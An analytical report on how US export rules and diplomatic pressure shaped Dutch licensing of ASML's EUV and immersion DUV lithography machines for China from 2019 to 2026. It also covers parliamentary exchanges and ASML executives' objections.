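# US pressure and Dutch sovereignty in export controls on ASML

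## How can the United States control a machine built in the Netherlands?

ASML is a Dutch company with its headquarters and main factory in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven. It makes lithography machines, which use light to print the patterns of computer chips onto silicon discs called wafers. A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers, and finer patterns allow more transistors to fit on it. Chipmakers worldwide buy these machines, and ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced kind.

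ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). ASML has never shipped one to China. The generation below, immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV) lithography, uses 193 nm light and a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. ASML sells its immersion machines as the TWINSCAN NXT, and most of the dispute between Washington and The Hague concerns them.

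An immersion machine cannot print the finest lines of a modern processor in a single exposure, so chipmakers use multipatterning, in which they expose the same layer several times with interlocking patterns. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control office, multipatterning enables older lithography machines to make "advanced-node" chips. For processors, that category starts at the 16/14 nm generation. Multipatterning works only if each exposure lands almost exactly on the last. Overlay is a machine's error, in nanometres, when it aligns a new pattern with the one already on the wafer.

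The US government cares about China's access to these machines because of what the chips they make can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) links advanced chips to weapons of mass destruction, surveillance, and AI that speeds up military planning and decisions. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted sales of finished AI chips to China. Controls on the machines are meant to keep Chinese factories from getting lithography equipment good enough to make substitutes for those chips.

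### Who licenses exports in the Netherlands

Dutch officials decide on Dutch exports under EU law. The EU Dual-Use Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, contains a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses. A company needs a licence to export a listed item from the EU, and its own member state decides whether to grant one. EUV machines are on the list, but immersion DUV machines were not when the dispute began. In 2023 the Dutch government introduced a licence requirement for them, using a power in the regulation that lets member states control further items on grounds of public security.

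In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022), a letter to parliament, the then foreign trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher wrote that the EU agrees the legal framework, but national governments decide on each licence. In the Netherlands, the foreign trade minister is responsible for those decisions. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs works closely with Customs, whose import and export office, the Centrale Dienst voor In- en Uitvoer (CDIU), handles the applications.

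When a product requires an export licence, officials judge each application separately before the product is exported, so the requirement is not in itself a ban. They consider the product's properties, its possible uses, the end user and the country of destination, and they draw on reports from the two Dutch intelligence services. For chip technology, the cabinet added three aims in December 2020: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid unwanted strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. The last two aims extend well beyond weapons and allow a minister to consider the position of Dutch industry.

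Schreinemacher also told parliament that the US chip controls of October 2022 affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff. Within a year, US controls were affecting Dutch companies directly.

### Counting the American parts

The US claim rests on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and which cover exports of civilian goods with military uses. An exporter first has to determine whether an item is subject to the EAR. If it is, the shipment may still not need a licence, depending on the item, the destination, the user and the use.

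Goods of US origin are subject to the EAR wherever they are. A foreign-made item must meet a further test, and the older of the two main tests is based on the value of its US content. Under this de minimis rule, the item is subject to the EAR if controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value, normally 25 percent for a shipment to China. Content counts only if it would need its own licence for that destination. If a $60 million machine contains $9 million of such content, the share is 15 percent and the rule does not bring the machine under the EAR. If it contains $18 million, the share is 30 percent and the machine is subject to the EAR, as a US-made one would be.

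ASML's machines contain American technology. Cymer, a subsidiary in San Diego, develops the lasers that supply the light for immersion DUV. But the 25 percent threshold was evidently too high to cover all the machines US officials wanted to control, because they removed it for some machines in October 2023.

The October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November of that year, set the threshold at zero for lithography machines that meet three technical conditions:

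- The wavelength of the light is 193 nm or longer.
- The smallest feature the machine can resolve is 45 nm or less.
- The overlay is greater than 1.50 nm but no greater than 2.4 nm.

The second condition separates immersion machines from dry ones. The rule defines the smallest feature a machine can print as 0.25 times the wavelength of its light, divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens handles. In an immersion machine, water between the lens and the wafer allows an aperture of about 1.35, which gives 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or roughly 36 nm. A dry machine with the same 193 nm light reaches an aperture of about 0.93, which gives 52 nm and puts it outside the control.

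The zero threshold also applies only when the machine will be used to develop or produce advanced-node logic chips. Under section 734.4(a)(3) of the EAR, it does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has the item on its own export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it has no need to add a control where another country maintains an equivalent one. But the operative text requires only that the item be listed, and sets no standard for how strict the other government's decisions must be. A footnote records that Japan had listed such equipment in July 2023, but does not mention the Netherlands.

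The United States also added machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or better to its control list, but it kept the ordinary de minimis threshold for them. Presumably a zero threshold was unnecessary because the Netherlands had begun requiring export licenses for those machines two months earlier.

The same rule restricts people as well as goods. An American needs a licence to ship or service certain chip equipment for China even when the equipment is not subject to the EAR. BIS narrowed this restriction in 2023 so that Americans could keep working for companies from the United States and close allies, which would include ASML.

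### Tracing a machine's ancestry

Companies had warned BIS that unilateral controls would encourage foreign manufacturers to "design out" American parts. A zero threshold strengthens that incentive, since a machine with no controlled American content escapes it. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) closes this gap because it can bring a foreign-made item under the EAR based on the technology behind it, even if no part of the item was made in the United States.

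The FDPR is really a family of rules, each for a particular combination of goods, destinations and users. BIS added two in December 2024, after it found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying chip tools from outside the United States that depended on US technology. Both accept any of three links between the machine and the United States:

1. The machine is the direct product of specified US technology or software.
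2. The machine comes from a factory that is itself the product of such technology, or whose major equipment is.
3. The machine contains a component, such as a chip, from a factory of that kind.

The third link has by far the widest reach. A lithography machine contains control chips, and if one of them comes from a factory in Taiwan whose major equipment includes an American etching tool, the whole machine meets the test. Probably every modern chipmaking tool contains at least one chip, and the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes, based on supply-chain data, that at least one such American tool was used to make any given chip. It therefore tells exporters to treat even a single chip in a machine as a warning sign that they must resolve before shipping.

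The two new versions differ in the goods and customers they cover. The first covers the most sensitive equipment, including EUV machines and immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or better. It applies when the exporter knows that the equipment is going to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The second covers a wider range of equipment, including less accurate immersion machines up to 2.4 nm, but only in transactions that involve companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified goods. A companion change set the de minimis threshold at zero for equipment under either version if it contains a US-origin chip.

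### Why ASML does not need a US licence for most machines

By themselves, these provisions would require a US licence for nearly every advanced machine that ASML might send to China. The December 2024 rule prevents that with a list of 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. An exporter in a listed country needs no US licence under the first version, as long as neither it nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country in the embargoed group.

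The text sets no condition on a listed country's own export controls, so the Netherlands would qualify even if it had none. Exporters in unlisted countries, such as South Korea and Taiwan, qualify only if their government has the same items on its export control list and applies the same licence review policy as the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the favourable treatment by saying that the listed governments belong to multilateral export-control regimes and have the authority to control the key equipment. A government can have that authority without using it. The list also includes Iceland and Croatia, so a record of controlling exports of chipmaking tools was almost certainly not the criterion.

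The exemption is generous to the Netherlands, but the United States can revoke it. A top-end immersion machine shipped from Veldhoven to China can still be subject to the EAR, even though the US government has chosen not to require a licence. BIS can change the list of exempt countries by issuing another rule, without prior notice or public comment. The list still contained the same 33 names in mid-December 2025, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*. Congress could also override the arrangement by passing the MATCH Act, an April 2026 bill. The Dutch government considers the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

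### The case of the NXT:1980i

From November 2023 to September 2024, ASML needed US permission to ship one of its Dutch-built machines, the TWINSCAN NXT:1980i, to some factories in China. The requirement depended on a difference of less than a nanometre in overlay, a measure of how accurately a machine aligns one layer of a chip with another.

The Dutch controls of 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less, which meant the NXT:2000i and later models. The 1980i, which is slightly less accurate, and its predecessor, the 1970i, fell outside them. The US controls covered both because they applied to machines with an overlay above 1.5 nm and up to 2.4 nm.

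In January 2024, ASML would have had to apply for a US licence to fill an order for a 1980i from a Chinese factory making 14 nm processors. These are advanced-node logic chips, and the Netherlands, as the exporting country, did not have the machine on its control list. Under those conditions the threshold for controlled American content was zero, so any amount in the machine was enough to require a licence. If the factory had made only older 28 nm chips for cars, the ordinary 25 percent test would have applied instead, and neither government would have required a licence for the machine on the basis of its overlay.

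On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government published an extension of its own licence requirement, which took effect the next day. The foreign trade minister, Reinette Klever, defended it on security grounds. ASML announced in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that, in line with section 734.4(a)(3), it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences for the 1970i and 1980i. No American official had to amend anything, because the exception had been in the US text since 2023 and the Dutch listing satisfied it.

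The extension moved the licensing decision to The Hague and increased the number of shipments that need a license. The American requirement had depended on what the customer meant to produce. The Dutch requirement applies to the machine itself and specifies no destination, so a machine for the car-chip factory now needs a license too. Section 734.4(a)(3) does not oblige the Netherlands to refuse a sale that the United States would have refused. ASML called the extension a technical change and expected no effect on its financial outlook for 2024.

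In December 2024 BIS moved this class of machine into a category for equipment that also has legitimate uses in older chip production. It judged that such equipment did not warrant a licence requirement for all of China, or a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse applications unless there is a special reason to grant them. But the United States still controls some shipments and transfers to Footnote 5 companies. ASML needs no US licence under the new FDPR to send such a company a 1980i from Veldhoven, but it does need one to send the same machine from Taiwan, which is outside the relevant group of US partners. It also needs one if its Chinese subsidiary transfers a machine to such a company from another user in China.

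The Netherlands decides whether to license direct shipments of the 1980i from Veldhoven for as long as the machine stays on the Dutch control list. If a later minister removed it, the zero threshold would apply again to sales for advanced logic production, without any new decision in Washington. The 33-country exemption would not prevent this, because it covers the December 2024 provisions but not section 734.4(a)(3). The Netherlands regained the licensing decision for this machine only by first adopting its own control.

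## Did the Dutch government set its own controls between 2019 and 2025?

Dutch ministers have said since 2019 that the Netherlands decides for itself which chipmaking machines may leave the country. Yet each of their main decisions came after a US request or a new US rule. The ministers may have shared the American concern about China and decided independently, or they may have given in to US pressure and presented the decisions as their own.

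### The EUV licence that lapsed in 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the machine, but American parts made up less than 25 percent of its value, so the US had no legal authority to stop the sale.

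US officials tried to persuade the Dutch government to stop ASML's sale of chip-making equipment to China. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, the two sides held at least four rounds of talks, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale in June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, US officials gave him a classified intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology.

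The licence had expired unused on 30 June. Dutch officials would normally have considered a renewal within eight weeks, a period that included the White House visit, but they issued no new licence. The government gave no reason. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said it had sovereign discretion over such licences and would not comment on individual cases. In January 2020 the US ambassador confirmed that the United States wanted to discourage exports of chip technology to China, according to Dutch News' *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

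The licence that lapsed was Dutch, and the US Commerce Department's audit had shown that US rules did not cover EUV machines. Later accounts are sometimes unclear about who made this decision. Fortune (2024), for example, attributes the end of EUV sales to US rules imposed in 2019.

Schreinemacher, by then foreign trade minister, told MPs in November 2022 that EUV machines were controlled because they were on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among many countries, and not because of a bilateral deal with the United States. The listing explains why ASML needed a licence but not why it failed to get one, since Wassenaar lets each member decide whether to allow an export. The Dutch government had approved this one in 2018.

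### Bargaining over immersion machines

The next US request concerned the older DUV machines. On 1 June 2022 the US deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, reportedly asked Schreinemacher to ban their export to China. Laurens Dassen, an MP for the pro-European party Volt (not ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen), asked her whether the report was true. In her reply of 8 November, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2022), she said the conversation was confidential, but answered "yes" when he asked whether she allowed for economic motives behind the proposed ban.

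The United States imposed its own chip controls in October 2022 and wanted allies to follow. Schreinemacher said publicly, in the week before a parliamentary question time on 22 November, that the US should not expect the Netherlands to adopt its approach without question, according to Bloomberg's *The Netherlands resists US call to ban more chip-making equipment sales*.

During question time (*Vragenuur*) in the Tweede Kamer, the Volt MP Marieke Koekkoek asked whether it was wise for the Netherlands to take a first step towards the United States. Schreinemacher rejected that description. She saw any restriction as a new Dutch assessment of Dutch national security, and promised to defend the country's economic interests as well. Koekkoek thought the Netherlands would be in a weak position alone against the US and Japan, and wanted the EU to negotiate as a bloc. Schreinemacher feared that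 if the Netherlands pooled its interests with those of other EU countries, the negotiators might end up giving DUV technology away to the US. She pointed out that Germany supplied parts of ASML's machines but did not have the technology itself.

Her argument assumes there was something to bargain over. A minister guided only by a security assessment would have little reason to worry about giving the technology "away". In *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*, the Dutch China specialists van der Lugt and van der Putten (2022) agreed with Koekkoek that the Netherlands should negotiate through the EU. They expected the costs to fall mainly on European companies, and noted that Japan had a commercial interest in the outcome because Nikon was ASML's only real competitor in advanced DUV machines.

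On 12 December the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported that the Netherlands had agreed to restrict exports. Two MPs from the liberal party D66 asked whether this was correct. Schreinemacher and the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, replied on 20 December that policy changes were not on the table "at this moment" (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma (beiden D66)*, 2022). In late January 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding with the United States. The ministers' reply may have been literally true, but it gave MPs little warning of this understanding.

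The US, Dutch and Japanese governments have never published the terms of their export controls deal. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pieced them together from US rules, Dutch law and conversations with people who knew of the talks. Those people confirmed that the Dutch and Japanese would restrict advanced lithography equipment and prevent "backfilling", in which their companies sell China replacements for tools that American companies may no longer supply. CSIS attributed the secrecy largely to fear of Chinese retaliation.

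Schreinemacher announced the Dutch part on 8 March 2023 in a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). The cabinet would require licences for the most advanced immersion DUV machines and for some deposition equipment, which lays thin films on a wafer. She gave technological developments and the geopolitical context as reasons, and added that talks with international partners had also shown the need for extra controls. She named neither China nor the United States. By 21 April, in the Tweede Kamer's *China* (2023), she was calling the measures country-neutral, meaning they did not single out any destination.

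Schreinemacher preferred to use the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, but Russia is a member and could block any addition. She therefore set up a national list, which took effect on 1 September 2023. The Dutch government also chose its own legal basis. CSIS had suggested invoking an EU provision on weapons of mass destruction, which matched the American justification, but Schreinemacher relied on a broader power to protect public security.

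### A licence withdrawn

Sales continued at first under the new requirement because the government had licensed some shipments until the end of 2023. Chinese chipmakers hurried to buy, and between July and November, China's imports of lithography machines rose more than fivefold to $3.7 billion.

On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of an export licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of customers in China (*Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024). ASML did not give the government's reason.

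Bloomberg's *US Pressured Netherlands to Block China-Bound Chip Machinery* (2024), published before ASML's statement, reported that the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had called the Dutch government about the remaining shipments in late 2023, according to people familiar with the matter. Dutch officials told the Americans to contact ASML directly. US officials did so, and ASML cancelled some shipments. The Dutch foreign ministry declined to comment.

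If this account is right, Dutch officials invited another government to ask a Dutch company to give up sales that they had themselves licensed. That is hard to reconcile with sole Dutch authority over exports. The Dutch government may still have had its own reasons to withdraw the licence. Chinese companies were stockpiling machines ahead of the deadline, and in 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made on ASML's immersion machines. The order of events is unclear, since neither ASML nor Bloomberg dated the withdrawal or said whether it came before the cancellations.

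### Servicing, and the extension of September 2024

US officials then turned to servicing, meaning the maintenance, parts and software that keep installed machines running. At a press conference on 27 March 2024, Alan Estevez, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said his agency was discussing with allies which equipment their companies should stop servicing. A reporter asked whether countries such as the Netherlands had the legal power to order this. Estevez replied that the governments were still working through the question, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

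*US pushes Netherlands, Japan to further restrict chipmaking equipment to China* (Freifeld, 2024) reported that he was due in the Netherlands in April and met the Dutch government again in June, hoping to build on the 2023 understanding. That summer the Biden administration also threatened to apply the foreign direct product rule to equipment from allied countries. Officials later backtracked and suggested that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be exempt, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis.

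In September 2024 the new foreign trade minister, Reinette Klever, brought the 1970i and 1980i under the Dutch licence requirement, which moved their licensing from the US to the Netherlands. She said she did this because technological advances had increased the security risks of exporting this equipment, especially given the geopolitical situation at the time (Dutch government, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024).

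The Dutch also had practical reasons for the extension. ASML had been applying for licences in two countries, and the news site Domino Theory considered the extension their best option, partly because further unilateral US pressure would have been untenable. The site linked the US threat specifically to servicing and doubted that the United States clearly had the legal power to carry it out.

US officials wanted a halt to servicing. Klever instead extended the 2023 rule's licence requirement for specially designed parts, software and technology from newer machines to the older ones. She told MPs that requiring licences did not mean officials would stop issuing them.

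### What Klever told parliament

Three groups of MPs sent Klever written questions about the extension, and she answered all of them on 4 October 2024. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD)* (2024), two members of the liberal-conservative VVD asked whether the government wanted to restrict ASML's exports to China. Klever answered "No" and said the measure was country-neutral and intended to control exports, not to restrict them. When they asked what role the United States had played, she repeated that the measure was country-neutral and added that the Netherlands was in close contact with many countries, including the US.

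Klever's distinction is legally correct, since the government can grant any application. In practice, a licence requirement also allows the government to refuse, and it had withdrawn part of a licence for Chinese customers only nine months earlier.

Members of GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, asked which further restrictions the United States wanted and what would happen if the Netherlands declined. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Hirsch en Thijssen (beiden GroenLinks-PvdA)* (2024), Klever called the controls national decisions based on national security and would not discuss confidential talks. She gave a similar reply about reported Chinese threats to shut ASML out of the Chinese market, so she was not withholding information only about the United States.

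Laurens Dassen pressed hardest, arguing that Chinese companies could make advanced chips on older ASML machines only by combining them with advanced American etching tools, which carve the printed pattern into the wafer. American companies could still sell those tools after the US government pressed the Dutch to stop EUV exports. In his account, the United States restricted them only in October 2022, after Dutch companies had demanded a level playing field. He asked how national security could justify curbs on Dutch lithography while American companies kept selling their etching tools.

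In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024), Klever disputed none of this. She said that she could not comment on talks with foreign partners, that the Netherlands shared their concerns, and that effective measures and a level playing field were important. She added that every country ultimately made its own assessment.

Dassen may have been slightly wrong about the date. Van der Lugt and van der Putten wrote in December 2022 that the October rules did not cover etching at all. Both accounts can be true if the rules did not name etching tools but still barred their sale to advanced factories. CSIS describes such a ban on any US chipmaking equipment for a Chinese factory producing advanced chips. Either way, the first US limits on etching tools came about three years after the EUV licence lapsed.

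His objection is more relevant to American motives than to Dutch ones. A Dutch minister could believe that EUV exports were dangerous even if the US was inconsistent. But one might expect such a minister to demand equivalent American restrictions. Klever would not say whether anyone had done so, or whether the United States had promised anything in return for the Dutch measures. She cited confidentiality in five of her answers to Dassen.

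Preserving Dutch technological leadership is one of the three aims that officials are supposed to weigh in every chip case. But when Dassen asked how refusing a licence would affect the competitive position of the Netherlands and the EU, Klever said that she had not investigated the precise implications of individual decisions and that those implications played no part in the decisions. She did say that the government kept business interests in view, but that security was decisive.

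Dassen asked further questions after a committee of the US House of Representatives requested details from ASML and four other equipment makers about their sales to China. Klever's answers of 18 December are in a second Tweede Kamer document titled *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024). She wrote that it was up to ASML how to respond. When Dassen asked how she would keep the company from becoming a pawn in the American contest with China, she said that the Netherlands took its security decisions independently. For the same reason, she saw no cause to use the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument.

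He also asked what she was preparing in case the United States imposed new restrictions on ASML. Klever replied that the company had sites in the US and was therefore bound by American rules, just as American companies in the Netherlands were bound by Dutch ones. This was a real concession, but it made the reach of US rules sound more ordinary than it is. They apply to ASML's machines mainly because the machines contain American parts and technology, regardless of where the company has offices.

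### More controls and a threat in 2025

Five weeks later, Prime Minister Dick Schoof was much franker about American pressure. "The Biden administration pushed very hard," he said in Davos on 22 January 2025, and he expected the Trump administration to do the same. He also said the two countries were "aligned" on China, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025).

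Further Dutch controls on certain measurement and inspection equipment took effect on 1 April 2025. The Dutch announcement did not mention the US rules of December 2024, but sources described the measures as closely aligned with American policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*. ASML would again apply for its licences to the Dutch government instead of the US government.

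The Trump administration wanted further restrictions. Hawkins, Koc and Leonard (2025) reported in *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden’s chip controls over China* that its officials met Dutch and Japanese counterparts early in 2025 to discuss limiting maintenance by ASML's engineers in China. In June, Estevez's successor, Jeffrey Kessler, complained to Congress that other countries were undermining US controls by backfilling. He threatened unilateral action if countries such as the Netherlands and Japan did not comply, according to van Gerven (2025) in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*.

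Van Gerven's article, published on 17 June, does not give the date of the hearing, but it was almost certainly held on 12 June 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025) lists Kessler as the only witness at a House subcommittee hearing that day. Kessler did not say where the allies fell short. Van Gerven suggested the gap was in servicing, which the Dutch government reportedly still allowed.

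### Independent judgement or compliance?

The public record suggests that American officials largely set the agenda, while Dutch ministers kept some control over how far to go and when. The order of events cannot show why the ministers acted, since they would have acted after a US briefing whether it persuaded them or they feared a US regulation.

The EUV case is the hardest to reconcile with the claim of independent judgement, because the Dutch government had already assessed and approved the sale, then changed its mind within about a year. If the intelligence report given to Rutte contained important new facts, he may have made a fresh judgement. Otherwise, he more likely deferred to an ally. "Compliance under threat" probably overstates what happened in 2019, since Reuters described persistent lobbying but no threat of punishment.

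The United States had made a threat by the summer of 2024, which explains the timing of Klever's extension better than her stated reason. Her concern about older machines was plausible, but the United States had already restricted the 1980i in October 2023, and Huawei's phone had appeared that year too. There is no public evidence of a new discovery in mid-2024, although the Dutch intelligence services may have made one.

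Servicing is better evidence of independence. US officials had been asking for a halt to servicing since at least March 2024, and in November 2025 Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Congress that the Dutch had still not fully matched US controls, including on servicing (McGuire 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*). CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* finds that missing legal powers only partly explain such gaps, and that allies' willingness to act also matters. The Dutch government clearly had the power to restrict parts and software, because both already needed a licence. But a government that complies reluctantly will also concede as little as it can, so the gap on servicing is better evidence that ministers could refuse US requests than of why they agreed to other controls.

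The Dutch cabinet set its three aims for chip exports in December 2020, nearly two years before the US controls of October 2022. This suggests that Dutch security policy was not simply copied from the American one, though the aims came too late to explain the EUV decision.

Better evidence exists, but most of it is secret. Dated assessments by the Dutch intelligence services would show whether Dutch concern about a machine came before the American request. The terms of the 2023 understanding and notes of Sullivan's call would show what the Americans demanded and whether they offered anything in return. MPs have seen some material. Only they could read the confidential annex to Schreinemacher's letter of 1 December 2022 (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2022), and officials briefed them privately that month.

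Licensing decisions would provide the most direct test. Klever's distinction between control and restriction matters in practice if Dutch officials, reviewing case by case, regularly approve sales that the United States would refuse, but it matters little if they refuse nearly all of them. In 2020 Reuters could trace the EUV licence in a public foreign ministry database. But Klever would not tell MPs how many licences for machine parts were in force for China, and CSIS warned in 2023 that the Dutch government could adopt a presumption of denial without announcing it.

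## What do ASML's leaders object to, and are they right?

ASML's leaders criticised the American campaign in public, while Dutch ministers cited confidentiality. Peter Wennink (chief executive until April 2024), his successor Christophe Fouquet and finance chief Roger Dassen objected in interviews, at conferences and on earnings calls.

ASML's formal statements are much milder than its leaders' remarks. On 4 September 2024 Fouquet said in New York that the national security case for restrictions was getting "harder and harder" to make. Two days later, when the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to two older machines, ASML said the change would "harmonize" licensing. ASML depends on governments for its licences, which probably explains some of the difference in tone.

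### A voice but no seat

In late January 2023, as the US, Dutch and Japanese governments were reaching their understanding, Wennink said on an earnings call that ASML had no representatives in the talks. Meyer (2023), in *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S. stymie Chinese*, quotes him as calling the discussion "geopolitical, not geobusiness", which sounds more like a description than a complaint. Wennink added that ASML was "definitely part of the discussion" and had the job of making sure people understood the industry.

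Wennink later said he had lobbied where possible to keep the restrictions from becoming too tight. The Dutch rule of 2023 was narrower than the ban US officials had reportedly requested, but it is unknown whether ASML's lobbying contributed to that.

### Who gained from the EUV decision?

Wennink was more pointed about fairness. "ASML has already sacrificed," he told the newspaper *NRC* in December 2022, according to Reuters' *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China* (2022). He said American companies selling alternative technology had benefited from the halt to EUV exports. China accounted for 15 percent of ASML's sales, but for 25 percent and sometimes more than 30 percent of sales at US equipment makers.

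The mechanism is plausible. Without EUV, SMIC had to rely on multipatterning, which needs a lot of etching and deposition equipment, mostly from American suppliers. Van Gerven reported this from the same interview in *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question*.

But multipatterning also takes more time on immersion machines, which ASML sells. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The gap that Wennink described in 2022 did not last. By 2025 China was ASML's largest market, with 33 percent of its revenue, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*.

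He also found it contradictory that American companies could sell China their most advanced chips while ASML could sell only older machines. His complaint was already partly out of date, because the United States had restricted sales of AI chips two months earlier.

### Is it still about security?

In July 2024, three months after stepping down, Wennink told the Dutch radio station BNR that people were basing discussions of the export controls on "ideology" rather than facts or data. Sterling (2024) reported that he also spoke of obligations to customers and staff in China after 30 years there. He said some in Washington may have thought he was a friend of China, but he was a friend to his customers, suppliers, employees and shareholders. That fairly describes a chief executive's duties, but it leaves others to weigh national security.

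The charge of ideology is too sweeping. The US rules depend on measurable properties such as overlay, and officials used supply-chain data in drafting them. Wennink made a factual argument in 2022. He said that chips for purely military uses were usually based on technology 10 to 15 years old, which companies could still sell to China. This may be true of missiles and tanks, but the US government is also worried about AI for military planning, which needs much newer chips.

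At the Citi conference on 4 September 2024, Fouquet said the US campaign had become more "economically motivated", according to TechCentral. Two months earlier, he had told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that China was making chips the West urgently needed, and that it made no sense to stop it from doing so. He said people had understood with Russian gas that they had to find alternatives first (Table.Media's *Chips* (2024)).

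That is a reasonable objection to limiting the production of older chips for cars and appliances, but the same machine can make both older and more advanced chips. In written testimony to the House for the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a US think tank, Dean Ball said that the Dutch government allowed certain Chinese companies to buy the NXT:1980i for older chips, and that the machines then went into storage or to more advanced production lines.

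It is hard to agree with Fouquet that the security case was weakening in 2024. Huawei's phone with the SMIC processor had appeared only the year before. By 2026 Huawei was producing its Ascend AI chips with the help of DUV machines, and IO+ describes those chips as central to China's progress in AI.

His argument that US policy is inconsistent was stronger. The US government has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Dassen made a related point on 14 October 2026. He said that the MATCH Act, a proposed US law to make allies match US controls, would block technology that was already eleven years old, although considerable quantities of 3 and 4 nm chips were entering China (Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026)). An American official could answer that selling China chips keeps it as a customer, while selling it machines helps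 it become a producer. This policy is coherent, but it is as much about industrial advantage as about security.

Fouquet later shifted his focus from the merits of the controls to who should decide on them. In an October 2024 interview, he asked what was right for the Netherlands and for Europe (Bloomberg Government, *ASML Chief Sees US Pushing for More China Chip Restrictions*, 2024). In March 2025, he told *The Economist* that Europe must "decide for itself what it wants" and warned that Europe's leading companies might leave without support (van Gerven, *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*, 2025).

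### The alleged EUV machine in China

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that an EUV machine might be operating in China. In an unusually blunt formal statement, ASML said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one.

The company also argued that nobody could move or run an EUV machine without its knowledge. In *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, Gore-Langton (2026) lists the reasons: each machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs around 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, and ASML builds only small numbers of them.

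The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. Senior officials, speaking anonymously, said there were signs that ASML was not acting in good faith and referred to exports of EUV-related equipment, which ASML denies. They declined to provide evidence because the information was sensitive.

Given ASML's argument, a complete, working machine is very unlikely to be in China. The argument is weaker for components, which are much easier to move and hide. But officials who make such a serious accusation have to support it with evidence, and they have not done so publicly. Wennink's complaint about debates without facts applies more to this accusation than to the written rules.

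### What China is worth to ASML

ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 33 percent in 2025. Most of that drop comes from growth elsewhere. In October 2026 the company forecast 2026 sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, about 36 percent more than in 2025, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). On those figures, sales to China fall from roughly €11 billion to €9 billion, while sales to everyone else rise by nearly €14 billion, to more than ASML's total sales in 2025.

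Fouquet predicted the fall in October 2025. He said sales to China would decline "significantly" from two very strong years, but he did not expect total sales to drop (Taipei Times (2025)).

The annual share also obscures a rebound in sales to China during the year. ASML (2026) reported sales of about €18 billion for the first half, and China accounted for roughly 16 percent of them, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). To reach 20 percent for the full year, sales to China would have to double in the second half, to about €6 billion. Fouquet attributed the strong Chinese demand to domestic investment and new factories. Some customers may also be buying ahead of the MATCH Act.

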